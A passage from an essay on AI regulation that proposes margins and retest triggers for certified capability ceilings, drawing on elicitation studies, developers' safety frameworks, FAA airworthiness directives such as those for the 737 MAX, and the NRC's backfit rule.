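In the process-based feedback study, a model trained with about 200 times as much computation scored 72% instead of 52%, so $b = 20/\log_{10} 200 \approx 8.7$ points per tenfold increase in computation. On that test, a gain of 5 would add about 6 points. A gain of 20 would add about 11 points, which sounds much less alarming than "equivalent to 20 times the training".

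The conversion can also give badly wrong estimates. Davidson and colleagues assumed the same kind of straight-line relationship for a model fine-tuned on mathematics papers, with its final answer chosen by a vote among its own answers, and got a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high. A regulator also cannot just multiply the gains from several methods, because Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining them but had too little data to estimate how steeply the returns diminish.

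The worst problem with using compute-equivalent gain for a ceiling is that it has no useful value when a bare model cannot do the task at all. Tests of hacking and autonomous work require running code or searching a network, which a model without a scaffold can't do, however much computation went into its training. Compute-equivalent gain is good evidence that cheap improvements can matter a great deal, but for most dangerous capabilities a regulator would do better to estimate the allowance from scores on similar tests.

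### Safety buffers in developers' frameworks

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer to allow for later improvements. A developer would test with the best methods available, treat the result as a lower bound, and apply protective measures before the model reached the level that caused concern. It could trigger those measures earlier by counting a task as passed at a lower success rate, or by requiring fewer passed tasks.

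Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model that succeeded on one attempt in ten at half the tasks, and never at the others, would have reached the threshold with an average success rate of 5%. That leaves a large buffer if the model becomes dangerous only when it succeeds reliably, but a much smaller one if an attacker can make dozens of attempts and needs only one to work.

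Later frameworks deal with the problem unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published policies on 65 criteria, including how they account for later enhancements such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on that criterion. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each. Anthropic committed to considering widely accessible enhancements when judging a model's capabilities, and Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. As the paper describes them, neither commitment sets the size of an allowance for later enhancements.

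Seven developers also scored 10% or less on how often they evaluate. Anthropic got full marks for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computation. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. A sixfold rise is a loose trigger for a ceiling, because a model that scored 12% at approval would have to reach 72% to trigger a retest. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on watching for outside changes, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

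These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's scores also appear to be based on the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. Still, the industry has written down very little that a regulator could adopt as a margin.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A regulator sets a ceiling of 30% on a test of hazardous tasks. Testers run the model 200 times with safeguards off, and it succeeds 24 times, or 12%. With the usual approximation for a 95% interval, the upper bound is

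$$u = 0.12 + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.165.$$

The regulator multiplies this bound by an allowance $a$ for later elicitation and approves the model if $au \le 30\%$. It sets $a = 1.6$, about the largest relative gain that the UK AI Security Institute found on its simulated attacks from a tenfold increase in budget. Since $1.6 \times 16.5\% = 26.4\%$, the regulator approves the model.

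An allowance of 2 would give 33%, and the regulator would refuse. The decision changes at an allowance of about 1.82, but no study in the previous section is precise enough to distinguish 1.6 from 2.

The bound of 16.5% is also too tight. The formula treats the 200 runs as independent, but suppose the testers ran 40 tasks five times each. A model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so the regulator learns less from the repeats than it would from new tasks. The repeats would be no problem if the regulator cared only about these 40 tasks, but it is using them as a sample of hazardous work in general.

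A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the upper bound rises to about 19.8%. Multiplying that bound by the original allowance of 1.6 gives 31.7%, which is above the ceiling. In this example, any correlation above about 0.31 reverses the approval, even with the same model and score. The testers could have avoided much of the added variance by running 200 different tasks once each.

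Multiplying by an allowance works poorly for very low scores. An allowance of 1.6 would have been far too small for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, where a later scaffold raised a very low score about tenfold. A low score can mean the model lacks the ability, or that one faulty step in the scaffold stops it on nearly every task. For scores near zero, the regulator should require testers to read the failed runs to find out why they failed, and should add a minimum number of points to the allowance.

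### When the holder must test again

A retest trigger is an event or date, named in the approval, that requires the holder to measure the capability again. The Code has a similar mechanism. Before release, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. It must update its report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined", for example because a listed condition has appeared.

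In the worked example, the justification holds only if later elicitation raises the score by a factor of no more than 1.6. The regulator could therefore require the holder to retest if a new scaffold raises a similar model's score on similar tasks by more than that, even if nobody has yet tried the scaffold on the approved model. This is more practical than requiring a retest for every new scaffold, since developers and hobbyists publish them constantly.

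The Code's other examples include most of the events a regulator would want to cover. They are further training, additional tools, more computation at the time of use, changes in how customers build the model into products, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. Another example is developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". This one matters most for a ceiling because it applies even when the holder has changed nothing.

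The retest trigger for larger budgets should depend on token prices as well as the holder's own limits. Attackers are limited by money, so if the price of a token falls by 90%, they can buy ten times as many tokens for the same amount. The regulator could require a retest whenever the cost of the approved budget halves. For new tools, the Code requires the developer to finish the update and the full risk assessment before a deliberate change reaches the market. A regulator could copy that rule.

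Fixed dates are useful because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change. The Code requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. It makes exceptions if a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, if the current model is at least as safe as a reference model the developer has already assessed, or if its "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last report (affordances include its access to tools and computing power).

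This last exception could defeat the purpose of a fixed date. A better scaffold improves evaluators' knowledge of a model's capability without changing the capability, so a developer could reasonably skip the six-monthly update for an unchanged model and never look for the new evidence that would require one. The exception might not apply if new tools on the market count as a change in affordances. A regulator certifying ceilings should remove the doubt by requiring a retest with current methods by a fixed date, even if the weights haven't changed.

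Not every trigger needs a full evaluation. The Code provides for lighter tests at points based on time, user access or computation, with a deeper assessment if the results warrant it. It suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most full evaluations. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that remeasuring training computation after every round of fine-tuning is impractical, since developers fine-tune a model many times and customers do so too. A short automated test after each important change, with a full retest if the score approaches the ceiling, would keep the work manageable.

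Outsiders also need a way to report findings to the regulator. The Code requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 working days. A report could trigger a mandatory retest by the holder within a fixed period if it named the weights, scaffold and budget and included the full record of the runs. The retest would come before anyone decided whether the ceiling had been wrong.

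The Code's deadlines are looser. Developers should finish most updates within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for them. They then have five working days to give the AI Office the new report, or up to 15 more if they act in good faith and send an interim one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. A certifying regulator would need to put the triggers and deadlines into the approval, so that a holder could not keep the approval while dropping the duty to retest.

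### Whether the margin is only a guess

Developers can fairly object that an allowance of 1.6 or 2 looks scientific but rests on a few studies of other models. If the invented model could not score above 20% under any method, an allowance of 2 would keep a harmless product off the market. Users would lose any benefit from it, and the regulator would probably never learn of the mistake, because few people would keep testing a model nobody could use.

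But approving the model with no margin is also a guess. It sets the allowance to exactly 1, which assumes that nobody will ever find a better way to use the model than its testers did. That might be nearly right for medical conversations, at least for larger token budgets. It is almost certainly wrong for hacking, because every model in the UK institute's short hacking tests was still improving at the largest budget. The objection is therefore a good reason to set different allowances for different capabilities and publish the evidence for each, but not to set them all to 1.

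The allowance should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If wrongly approving a model would do nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, the regulator should refuse whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 10%. It would then want an allowance that covers later gains in nine cases out of ten. No one has the data to calculate that allowance properly, but a regulator could start collecting it by recording the allowance for each approved model and the best score anyone later achieved.

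Mistakes about downloadable weights are the hardest to correct, because the developer can't recall every copy. A holder that runs the model on its own servers has more options. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use the model and can stop dangerous enhancements. In the worked example, if the testers first corrected the confidence bound, a regulator could reasonably accept 1.6 for a hosted model with good monitoring and insist on 2 for the same model with public weights.

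## How airworthiness directives correct an approved aircraft design

Some approvals will turn out to be wrong while people are using the product, whatever margin the regulator leaves. Aviation authorities face this problem often enough that they have a standard tool for it, the airworthiness directive, which can apply to a whole aircraft, an engine, a propeller or an appliance. The authority usually leaves the type certificate in force and adds conditions, such as a new part, a repeated inspection or a limit on how crews may fly. Airlines that meet the conditions can keep flying a design that the authority believes is defective.

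The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues airworthiness directives under Part 39 of the aviation regulations. Some of the manufacturer's duties are in Part 21, which covers certification.

### From a defect to an order

The process often starts with the manufacturer. Section 21.3, which the repair-industry association ARSA (2023) reprints for training, requires the holder of a type certificate to report any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has caused one of a list of occurrences. The holder need not report a failure that it attributes to improper maintenance or use, or one that somebody else has already reported. In ARSA's reprint, the holder has 24 hours, with some allowance for weekends, from the moment it "has determined" that a reportable failure occurred, so it can take months to reach that conclusion without missing the deadline.

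The FAA then assesses the risk, using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) for airliners. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that the FAA uses the results both to decide whether a condition is unsafe and to choose a correction. A Corrective Action Review Board decides whether the case needs a directive, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*.

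The legal test has two parts. Under section 39.5, in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that:

1. an unsafe condition exists in the product, and
2. other products built to the same type design probably have the condition too, or will develop it.

The second finding distinguishes a fault in the design from a fault in one aircraft, such as a bad repair. Neither finding requires that anyone broke a rule. An approved design can meet every requirement and still be unsafe, just as testing with a better scaffold can show that a capability ceiling is too low even though the developer has complied with all its conditions.

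The FAA can issue the order in three ways, which differ in how soon it takes effect and when the public can comment. The table combines descriptions from the FAA and from *Airworthiness Directive*, a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary.

| Route | When the FAA uses it | Public comment | Who must comply, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, then final rule | The normal case | Before the final rule | All operators, from the date in the final rule |
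| Immediately adopted rule | The correction cannot wait 60 days | After adoption | All operators, from the date in the published rule |
| Emergency directive | Operators must act at once | After later publication | Each owner or operator, on receiving it |

The FAA sends an emergency directive directly to registered owners and operators and asks for comments only afterward, when it publishes the directive as a final rule. It may change the rule in response to those comments.

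### What the holder and the operators must do

The manufacturer designs the correction and the operator carries it out. Section 21.99, in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, applies once the FAA has issued a directive. If the FAA finds that the design must change and asks for a correction, the certificate holder must submit one for approval. The holder must then make the approved design data available to every operator of the product, and must also build the correction into new aircraft.

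The operator's duty is stricter, because anyone who operates a product that doesn't meet an applicable directive violates section 39.7, and each flight is a separate violation. A directive can require inspections or repairs, or impose operating limits. The FAA stated in *Airworthiness Directives* (2001), which proposed the current wording of Part 39, that it meant to keep broad authority to require whatever correction it judged most effective.

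Under section 39.15, a directive applies to every product it identifies, even if someone has modified or repaired the part it addresses. If the alteration makes the required work impossible, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method. The request must propose specific actions unless the owner can show that the alteration has already removed the unsafe condition.

Under Section 39.19, anyone may propose a different correction or deadline if it provides an acceptable level of safety, but may use it only after the responsible FAA manager approves it. The FAA can also permit an aircraft to fly to a repair base, sometimes with extra restrictions, and can refuse if it thinks the flight would be unsafe.

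The country responsible for an aircraft's design normally issues the first directive, and SKYbrary reports that other authorities usually require compliance with it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopts such foreign directives automatically unless it has issued a different one before they take effect. Authorities can therefore act on a finding across the world fleet without each country repeating the investigation.

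### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from this sensor activated MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people.

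The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), which published the directive a month later, gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual. Crews that encountered the fault were to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, which already existed, as a briefing for the House Transportation Committee (2019) noted. The FAA described the directive as interim action and said it might consider further rules if it later identified a final action, but it set no date for correcting the software.

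The directive did not mention MCAS either. Most MAX crews had never heard of the system, because Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to leave it out of the crew manual and the FAA had agreed. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority reported in its *Final Committee Report* that the FAA had named MCAS in a draft and then removed it. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency, when they needed to recognise the runaway stabilizer rather than work out its cause.

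This has some merit, since a crew with only a few seconds to act needs an instruction more than an explanation, but it assumes the crew will recognise the emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that a faulty sensor produced quite different signs from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. She thought the directive's long list of possible symptoms would not help crews identify the fault, and she criticised the FAA for requiring no training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, when many of them had asked for information.

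In December the FAA estimated what would happen if nobody corrected the software. According to the committee, it forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 accidents over about 45 years and says the forecast assumed no improvements after the first crash. The committee, however, states that the forecast applied even with the emergency directive in force. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) supports the committee, reporting that the FAA assumed 99 in 100 crews could comply with the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds.

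A rough calculation from these figures suggests why the FAA may have thought it could wait. On the committee's version, the forecast works out at one crash per

$$\frac{4{,}800 \times 30}{15} = 9{,}600$$

aircraft-years. The FAA expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019. If about 350 aircraft flew for the eight months until then, they would accumulate some 233 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash would be between 2% and 3%. This is not the FAA's own calculation, and it treats every aircraft-year as equally risky. But it shows how a forecast that looks intolerable over the life of a fleet can look small over a few months.

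The result depended almost entirely on the assumption that 99% of crews would respond in time. If one crew in ten failed to do so, the same calculation would give about 150 crashes over the life of the fleet and a more than 20% chance of a crash before July. Boeing had evidence that should have cast doubt on the assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents but told the committee it could find no record of giving it to the FAA. One pilot's result cannot establish a failure rate, but it was a good reason to test more crews before assuming that 99% would respond in time.

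On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after takeoff. The two accidents killed 346 people. The next day the FAA told other authorities that it had no data to justify action. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the aircraft anyway, and the FAA followed three days after the crash (House Transportation Committee, 2020). The agency used an emergency order of prohibition, not an airworthiness directive (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2020).

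The investigation that followed identified seven safety issues, and Boeing rewrote the software so that it used two flight control computers at once. In August 2020 the agency proposed the permanent correction, in FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), and invited comments. The final version, which the FAA adopted that November, replaced the 2018 directive and set the terms for returning to service:

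- new software for the flight control computers and the cockpit displays
- revised crew procedures in the flight manual
- rerouted wiring to the stabilizer
- a test of the angle-of-attack sensors on each aircraft
- an operational readiness flight

The FAA had left the type certificate in force during the 20-month grounding, so Boeing did not need to apply for a new one. But no operator could fly the MAX again without making these changes.

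The first order was too weak because it left the dangerous software in place and relied on crews to counteract it within seconds, without telling them what the software did or requiring them to practise. It also had no expiry date. A Boeing official told pilots in November 2018 that the company would finish the new software in perhaps six weeks, but the order did not restrict the aircraft if Boeing took longer. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, so the number of people exposed to the fault kept growing.

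The FAA had the legal power to do more, since a directive can impose any operating limit the agency thinks necessary. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019 by saying that the agency had not known the root cause of the first accident. He undercut this defence in later written answers, where he stated that when the FAA issued the 2018 directive, it had already decided that the permanent solution was to change the design of MCAS.

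### The Airbus A320

EASA acted much faster on a less serious event in 2025. On 30 October, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped without a command from the pilots while the autopilot was on. EASA's emergency directive (2025) describes a brief and limited loss of altitude followed by an uneventful flight. But Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that the aircraft diverted to Tampa and some passengers went to hospital.

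Airbus suspected one version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. It said publicly that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. EASA more cautiously called a malfunction of the computer a possible contributing factor. It warned that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators (the control surfaces that raise and lower the nose) far enough to overload the airframe.

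Airbus alerted operators on 28 November, and EASA issued its emergency directive late the same day. FLYER (2025) reports that the directive took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November and that operators had to replace or modify the affected computers before further flight. According to Ewing, the only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to move an aircraft. The FAA sent US operators its own emergency order and published it in January 2026 as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

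AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall* puts the number of recalled aircraft at over 6,000. EASA's directive required action on aircraft that had the L104 version of the computer and were in one of the configurations Airbus had listed. The trade-press figure therefore describes the reach of the recall, not the number of aircraft found to have a fault.

The correction was to install L103+, a software version that EASA accepted as serviceable, and to stop installing L104. Judging by the numbers, L103+ was the earlier version, so many operators could probably solve the problem by returning to older software. In 2026 EASA proposed a follow-up directive on the same computers (EASA, 2026) and then issued it.

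EASA acted before there was a fatal accident or a settled cause, and the MAX case suggests that it was right. But its choice was easier because operators already had an acceptable replacement, whereas Boeing had to write and test new software while the MAX was grounded. A developer whose AI model exceeds its ceiling is likely to be in Boeing's position, because the capability was in the approved weights from the start and there may be no earlier version to restore.

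### Where cost comes in

Once the FAA has made the two findings in Section 39.5, Part 39 does not require it to show that the correction is worth the cost. Part 39 also does not define an unsafe condition numerically, so the agency has considerable discretion in deciding how much risk is too much.

Airworthiness directives include cost estimates. For the November 2018 order, the FAA estimated that inserting pages in a manual would take one hour of work, at $85, for each of 45 US-registered aircraft, a total of $3,825. The estimate left out foreign aircraft, although there were roughly 240 MAX aircraft worldwide by then, and it could not reflect the cost of leaving the software uncorrected. Such estimates also don't determine who should ultimately pay.

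Cost does sometimes matter. The FAA acknowledged in its 2001 proposal that Executive Order 12866, a presidential instruction on federal rules, directs agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. The agency certified that the 2018 directive was not a "significant regulatory action" under that order. Cost can also influence which correction the FAA chooses and how long it gives operators to comply, and an operator that finds a cheaper method can propose it under section 39.19. The aviation standard allows such savings as long as the result is safe enough, but a manufacturer can't defeat a directive merely by showing that the correction is expensive.

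### Dependence on the manufacturer's data

The most serious criticism of this system is that the FAA depends on the manufacturer for much of what it knows. Boeing's analysis prompted the 2018 directive, and the FAA's list of warning signs was almost identical to one Boeing had sent to airlines the day before. The simulator result that contradicted the FAA's assumption about crews was in Boeing's files.

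A regulator may not learn of a defect if the holder judges that it doesn't affect safety, as happened with another MAX feature. The aircraft had an alert to warn pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which made up less than 20% of the fleet. It decided that the defect did not affect safety and postponed the correction until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert and had not told the FAA or the airlines.

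The FAA agreed with Boeing that safety rules did not require the alert. But the alert was part of the approved type design, so it had to work on every aircraft Boeing produced. The House committee knew of no penalty for the failure.

Part of the problem was inside the FAA. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that engineers responsible for certifying the MAX had not learned of changes to its flight-control system, although government staff involved in flight tests had. More data from Boeing would not have helped much if it never reached those engineers. In a later audit, the Department of Transportation OIG (2021) blamed weaknesses in certification and in the FAA's delegation of work to Boeing.

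Looking for violations would not have been enough either. In February 2019, three months after the FAA had declared the condition unsafe, its office overseeing Boeing drafted a review of MCAS and found no noncompliance. The office noted some questionable assumptions but concluded that they needed no corrective action. The FAA never finished the review because the second crash happened first.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It requires makers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that operate the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also ordered an independent review of TARAM, the method behind the forecast of 15 crashes. The Inquirer's *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports after Boeing 737 MAX* (2022) reports that the National Academies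 recommended several improvements, including more systematic risk modelling. They also asked the FAA to convene an industry committee to develop guidance. Transportation Today reports that Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, took the review as proof that the agency could collect and use data better.

These reforms should make it harder to conceal a system like MCAS and easier to notice a weak assumption in a forecast. The regulator still depends on the manufacturer, which has most of the test results and the engineers who understand them. The manufacturer also has some discretion over reporting, because under the 2023 text of the rule, the 24 hours still start only when it has determined that a reportable failure occurred.

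## How the backfit rule limits new demands on approved reactors

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, the owner of a US nuclear plant can sometimes defeat a new safety demand by showing that it costs too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, must follow a backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, before it makes an owner change an approved plant. The NRC can order anything it finds necessary for adequate protection, the level of safety that US law requires regardless of cost. If it wants more from an owner who already meets every requirement, it must show that the improvement is substantial and worth the cost.

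### What counts as a backfit

The eCFR's *Backfitting* defines a backfit as a change or addition to a plant's equipment or design, to its design approval or manufacturing licence, or to the procedures or organisation needed to design, build or run it. The change must result from a new or amended rule, or from a staff position that interprets existing rules differently from before, and it must come after a cut-off date, such as the day the NRC issued the operating licence.

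The backfit rule covers new interpretations of existing regulations, so NRC staff can't avoid it by reinterpreting a regulation instead of amending it. Suppose a regulation requires a pump to survive an earthquake, and for twenty years the staff have accepted one method of calculating whether it would. If they now require a stricter method and the plant needs a stronger pump as a result, that is a backfit, even though the text of the regulation hasn't changed.

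*Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), a handbook for NRC staff and the industry, excludes voluntary measures, purely administrative matters and specific requirements that Congress has written into a statute from the rule. It also excludes requests for information, which have a lighter test. The NRC must show that the possible safety significance of the issue justifies the burden of answering, unless it is only checking compliance with the current licence. An order to retest an AI model without changing it would resemble a request for information.

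An owner can also lose the rule's protection when it applies for permission to change its plant. The NRC may then attach a new requirement that the owner did not request. The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines*, a 2020 draft that revises the 1990 handbook, calls this "forward fitting" and has a separate procedure for it.

### The three routes

The NRC can justify a backfit in three ways. The table combines the rule's wording with Allison and colleagues' account of cost.

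| Route | What the NRC must find | What it must document | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-justified improvement | The change substantially increases overall protection, and this justifies its direct and indirect costs at that plant | A systematic analysis that considers nine listed factors where they are relevant | Yes |
| Compliance exception | The plant needs the change to comply with its licence, NRC rules or orders, or the owner's written commitments | An evaluation that gives the objectives, the reasons and the basis for using the exception | No |
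| Adequate-protection exception | The plant needs the change for adequate protection, or the NRC is defining or redefining what is adequate | The same kind of evaluation | No |

A cost-justified improvement must have a substantial benefit, and that benefit must justify the cost. Even a very cheap change fails if its benefit is tiny. The analysis covers the risk to the public from a release of radioactive material, workers' exposure to radiation, the costs of installation and lost operating time, and any danger from making the plant more complicated to run. The NRC's executive director for operations (its most senior staff official) or someone he designates must approve every analysis.

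The NRC also considers whether a backfit is interim or final and, if interim, the reason for imposing it on that basis. The FAA could have applied a similar test to its interim order on the 737 MAX.

When an exception applies, the NRC can skip the cost-benefit analysis but must still produce a written evaluation. If the action must take effect immediately, the evaluation can follow it. An owner with several ways to comply or to reach adequate protection can ordinarily choose among them. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may still consider cost, as long as the chosen method achieves the objective.

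### How the courts took cost out of adequate protection

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the first backfit rule in 1970. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the NRC to impose a long series of new requirements, and plant owners complained that these came without clear priorities or much attention to cost. In 1981 the agency set up a committee of senior managers to review demands that would affect more than one plant. The NRC rewrote the backfit rule in 1985.

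The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group and longtime critic of the NRC, challenged the 1985 version in court. It argued that the rule would let the agency weigh money against the basic level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act guarantees. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC read the Act as giving the NRC two powers. The NRC must ensure adequate protection without considering cost. It may also demand safety beyond that level, and may consider cost when it does so. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the rule did not make clear which power it governed.

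The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with the exceptions in their present form. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, partly because the NRC had still not defined adequate protection. This time the court upheld the rule and allowed the agency to decide case by case what protection is adequate.

The law is clear that cost is irrelevant to requirements needed for adequate protection and relevant to those that go beyond it. But the NRC has no general formula for determining whether a particular plant meets that standard. The agency can also change the standard, because redefining adequate protection is one of the grounds for using the exception.

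### A worked cost-benefit calculation

The NRC converts radiation doses into dollars using a value per person-rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and if a thousand people each receive one rem, their combined dose is a thousand person-rem. NRC guidance issued in 2022 (NUREG-1530, Revision 1) sets the value at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. The NRC calculated this by multiplying a value of about $9 million per statistical life by an estimated 0.00058 cancer deaths per person-rem.

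The following plant is invented. A new valve would reduce the yearly chance of a large release by 1 in 100,000. Such a release would give the surrounding population 2 million person-rem, and the plant has 20 years left to run. The valve therefore avoids an expected 20 person-rem a year, worth $104,000. With a discount rate of 7%, a benefit of one dollar a year for 20 years is worth about $10.60 today, so the total health benefit is

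$$10^{-5} \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times \$5{,}200 \times 10.6 \approx \$1.1\text{ million}.$$

If this were the only benefit, a valve costing $1 million would pass the cost test and one costing $2 million would fail. Under the NRC's previous value of $2,000 per person-rem, the benefit would have been about $420,000 and both valves would have failed. With the current value and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $1.5 million.

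A full analysis would include the property damage that the valve prevents and the cost of lost operating time. If the release would also cause $20 billion of damage, avoiding it adds about $2.1 million, almost twice the health benefit. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales for every day it is shut. A backfit that needed four extra days of outage would therefore cost more than the combined benefit of $3.2 million, even excluding the price of the valve.

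All of these figures depend on the estimated chance of an accident. If the valve really reduced that chance by 1 in 10,000, the combined benefit would be $32 million. A cost test can be consistent and still give the wrong answer if the accident model is wrong. The FAA's forecast for the 737 MAX had the same weakness.

### The orders after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders to US plants. The NRC did not base any of the orders on a finding that the benefits justified the costs.

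Order EA-12-049 required plants to be able to cool the reactor core and spent fuel, and keep the containment intact, after an external event worse than their designers had allowed for. The Commission imposed the order as necessary for adequate protection and gave the same basis for EA-12-050, which required reliable vents at boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment. Operators at Fukushima had struggled to vent similar containments without power.

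EA-12-051 had a different legal basis. It required reliable instruments to measure the water level in spent fuel pools, because uncertainty about the pools had distracted the people managing the accident in Japan. The Commission called the instruments a significant improvement and exempted the order from the backfit rule and from the separate rule that protects certified designs, rather than basing the order on adequate protection.

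This exemption suggests that the three routes are not a complete list, since the Commission decided not to apply its own backfit rule. The instruments were a sensible response to an accident, but an owner could reasonably ask how much protection the rule gives if the Commission can set it aside when an improvement seems important enough.

On the same day, the NRC asked owners to re-examine the earthquake and flood hazards at their plants. It used its power to request information, so it did not have to justify any change to the plants until it had seen the answers.

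### The Exelon appeal

The NRC and Exelon, which ran the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, disputed whether the agency could call a new judgement a matter of compliance. The dispute concerned the emergency cooling system, which could start by mistake and pump in so much water that safety valves released water as well as steam. If a valve then stuck open, a minor event would become a leak of reactor coolant.

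The NRC accepted Exelon's analysis of this event in licensing decisions in 2001 and 2004. In October 2015 its staff concluded that those approvals were mistaken because Exelon had not properly shown that the valves would close again after passing water. They ordered a correction under the compliance exception, so they did not have to show that it was worth the cost.

Exelon lost its first appeal within the agency in May 2016. It then appealed to Victor McCree, the executive director for operations, who appointed a panel to review the case. In September 2016 he reversed the staff's decision.

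The panel relied on the NRC's explanation of the exception when it issued the rule in 1985. The exception was meant for an owner that had failed to meet known and established standards because of an omission or a mistake of fact. A new interpretation of what counts as compliance did not qualify. The panel found that the earlier reviewers had known the relevant facts and made a reasonable judgement under the standards of the time. The staff in 2015 simply disagreed with that judgement, so they needed a basis other than this exception.

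This decision protects owners from a regulator that changes its mind, but it makes errors harder to correct. If the earlier reviewers had been wrong about the valves, the danger would have been the same whether they had missed a fact or judged it badly. The staff could still have acted on the valves by showing that adequate protection required it or that the benefits justified the cost. The difference between a mistake of fact and a new judgement also matters when a better scaffold disproves an AI model's capability ceiling.

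### The stronger protection for certified designs

The NRC can certify a standard reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. Companies that want to build the reactor can then cite the certification in their applications, and the NRC does not review the settled parts of the design again. A design certification is the closest nuclear equivalent of an aircraft's type certificate.

Section 52.63 gives these designs stronger protection than section 50.109 gives an individual plant. The eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications* opens by overriding the backfit rule while a certification is in effect. The NRC generally has to make a new rule to change the certified information, and it needs one of seven grounds:

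- compliance with the regulations that applied when the NRC certified the design
- adequate protection
- a reduction in unnecessary regulatory burden that maintains protection
- design details that the original certification left to be settled later
- correction of material errors in the certified information
- a substantial increase in safety, reliability or security that justifies its cost
- greater standardisation

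The compliance ground is narrower than the one for an ordinary plant because it covers only the regulations in force at certification. CustomsMobile's *Finality of standard design certifications*, a copy of the parallel provision for newer reactor types, has the same restriction. If the NRC tightens a regulation ten years later, it can't argue that the certified design now fails to comply. The ground for material errors is closest to what a regulator would need for an AI model whose certified ceiling proved too low.

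The NRC has even less freedom to order a change at just one plant that uses a certified design. The change must be necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with the original regulations, and there must also be special circumstances. The agency can't order the change just because its benefits justify its costs.

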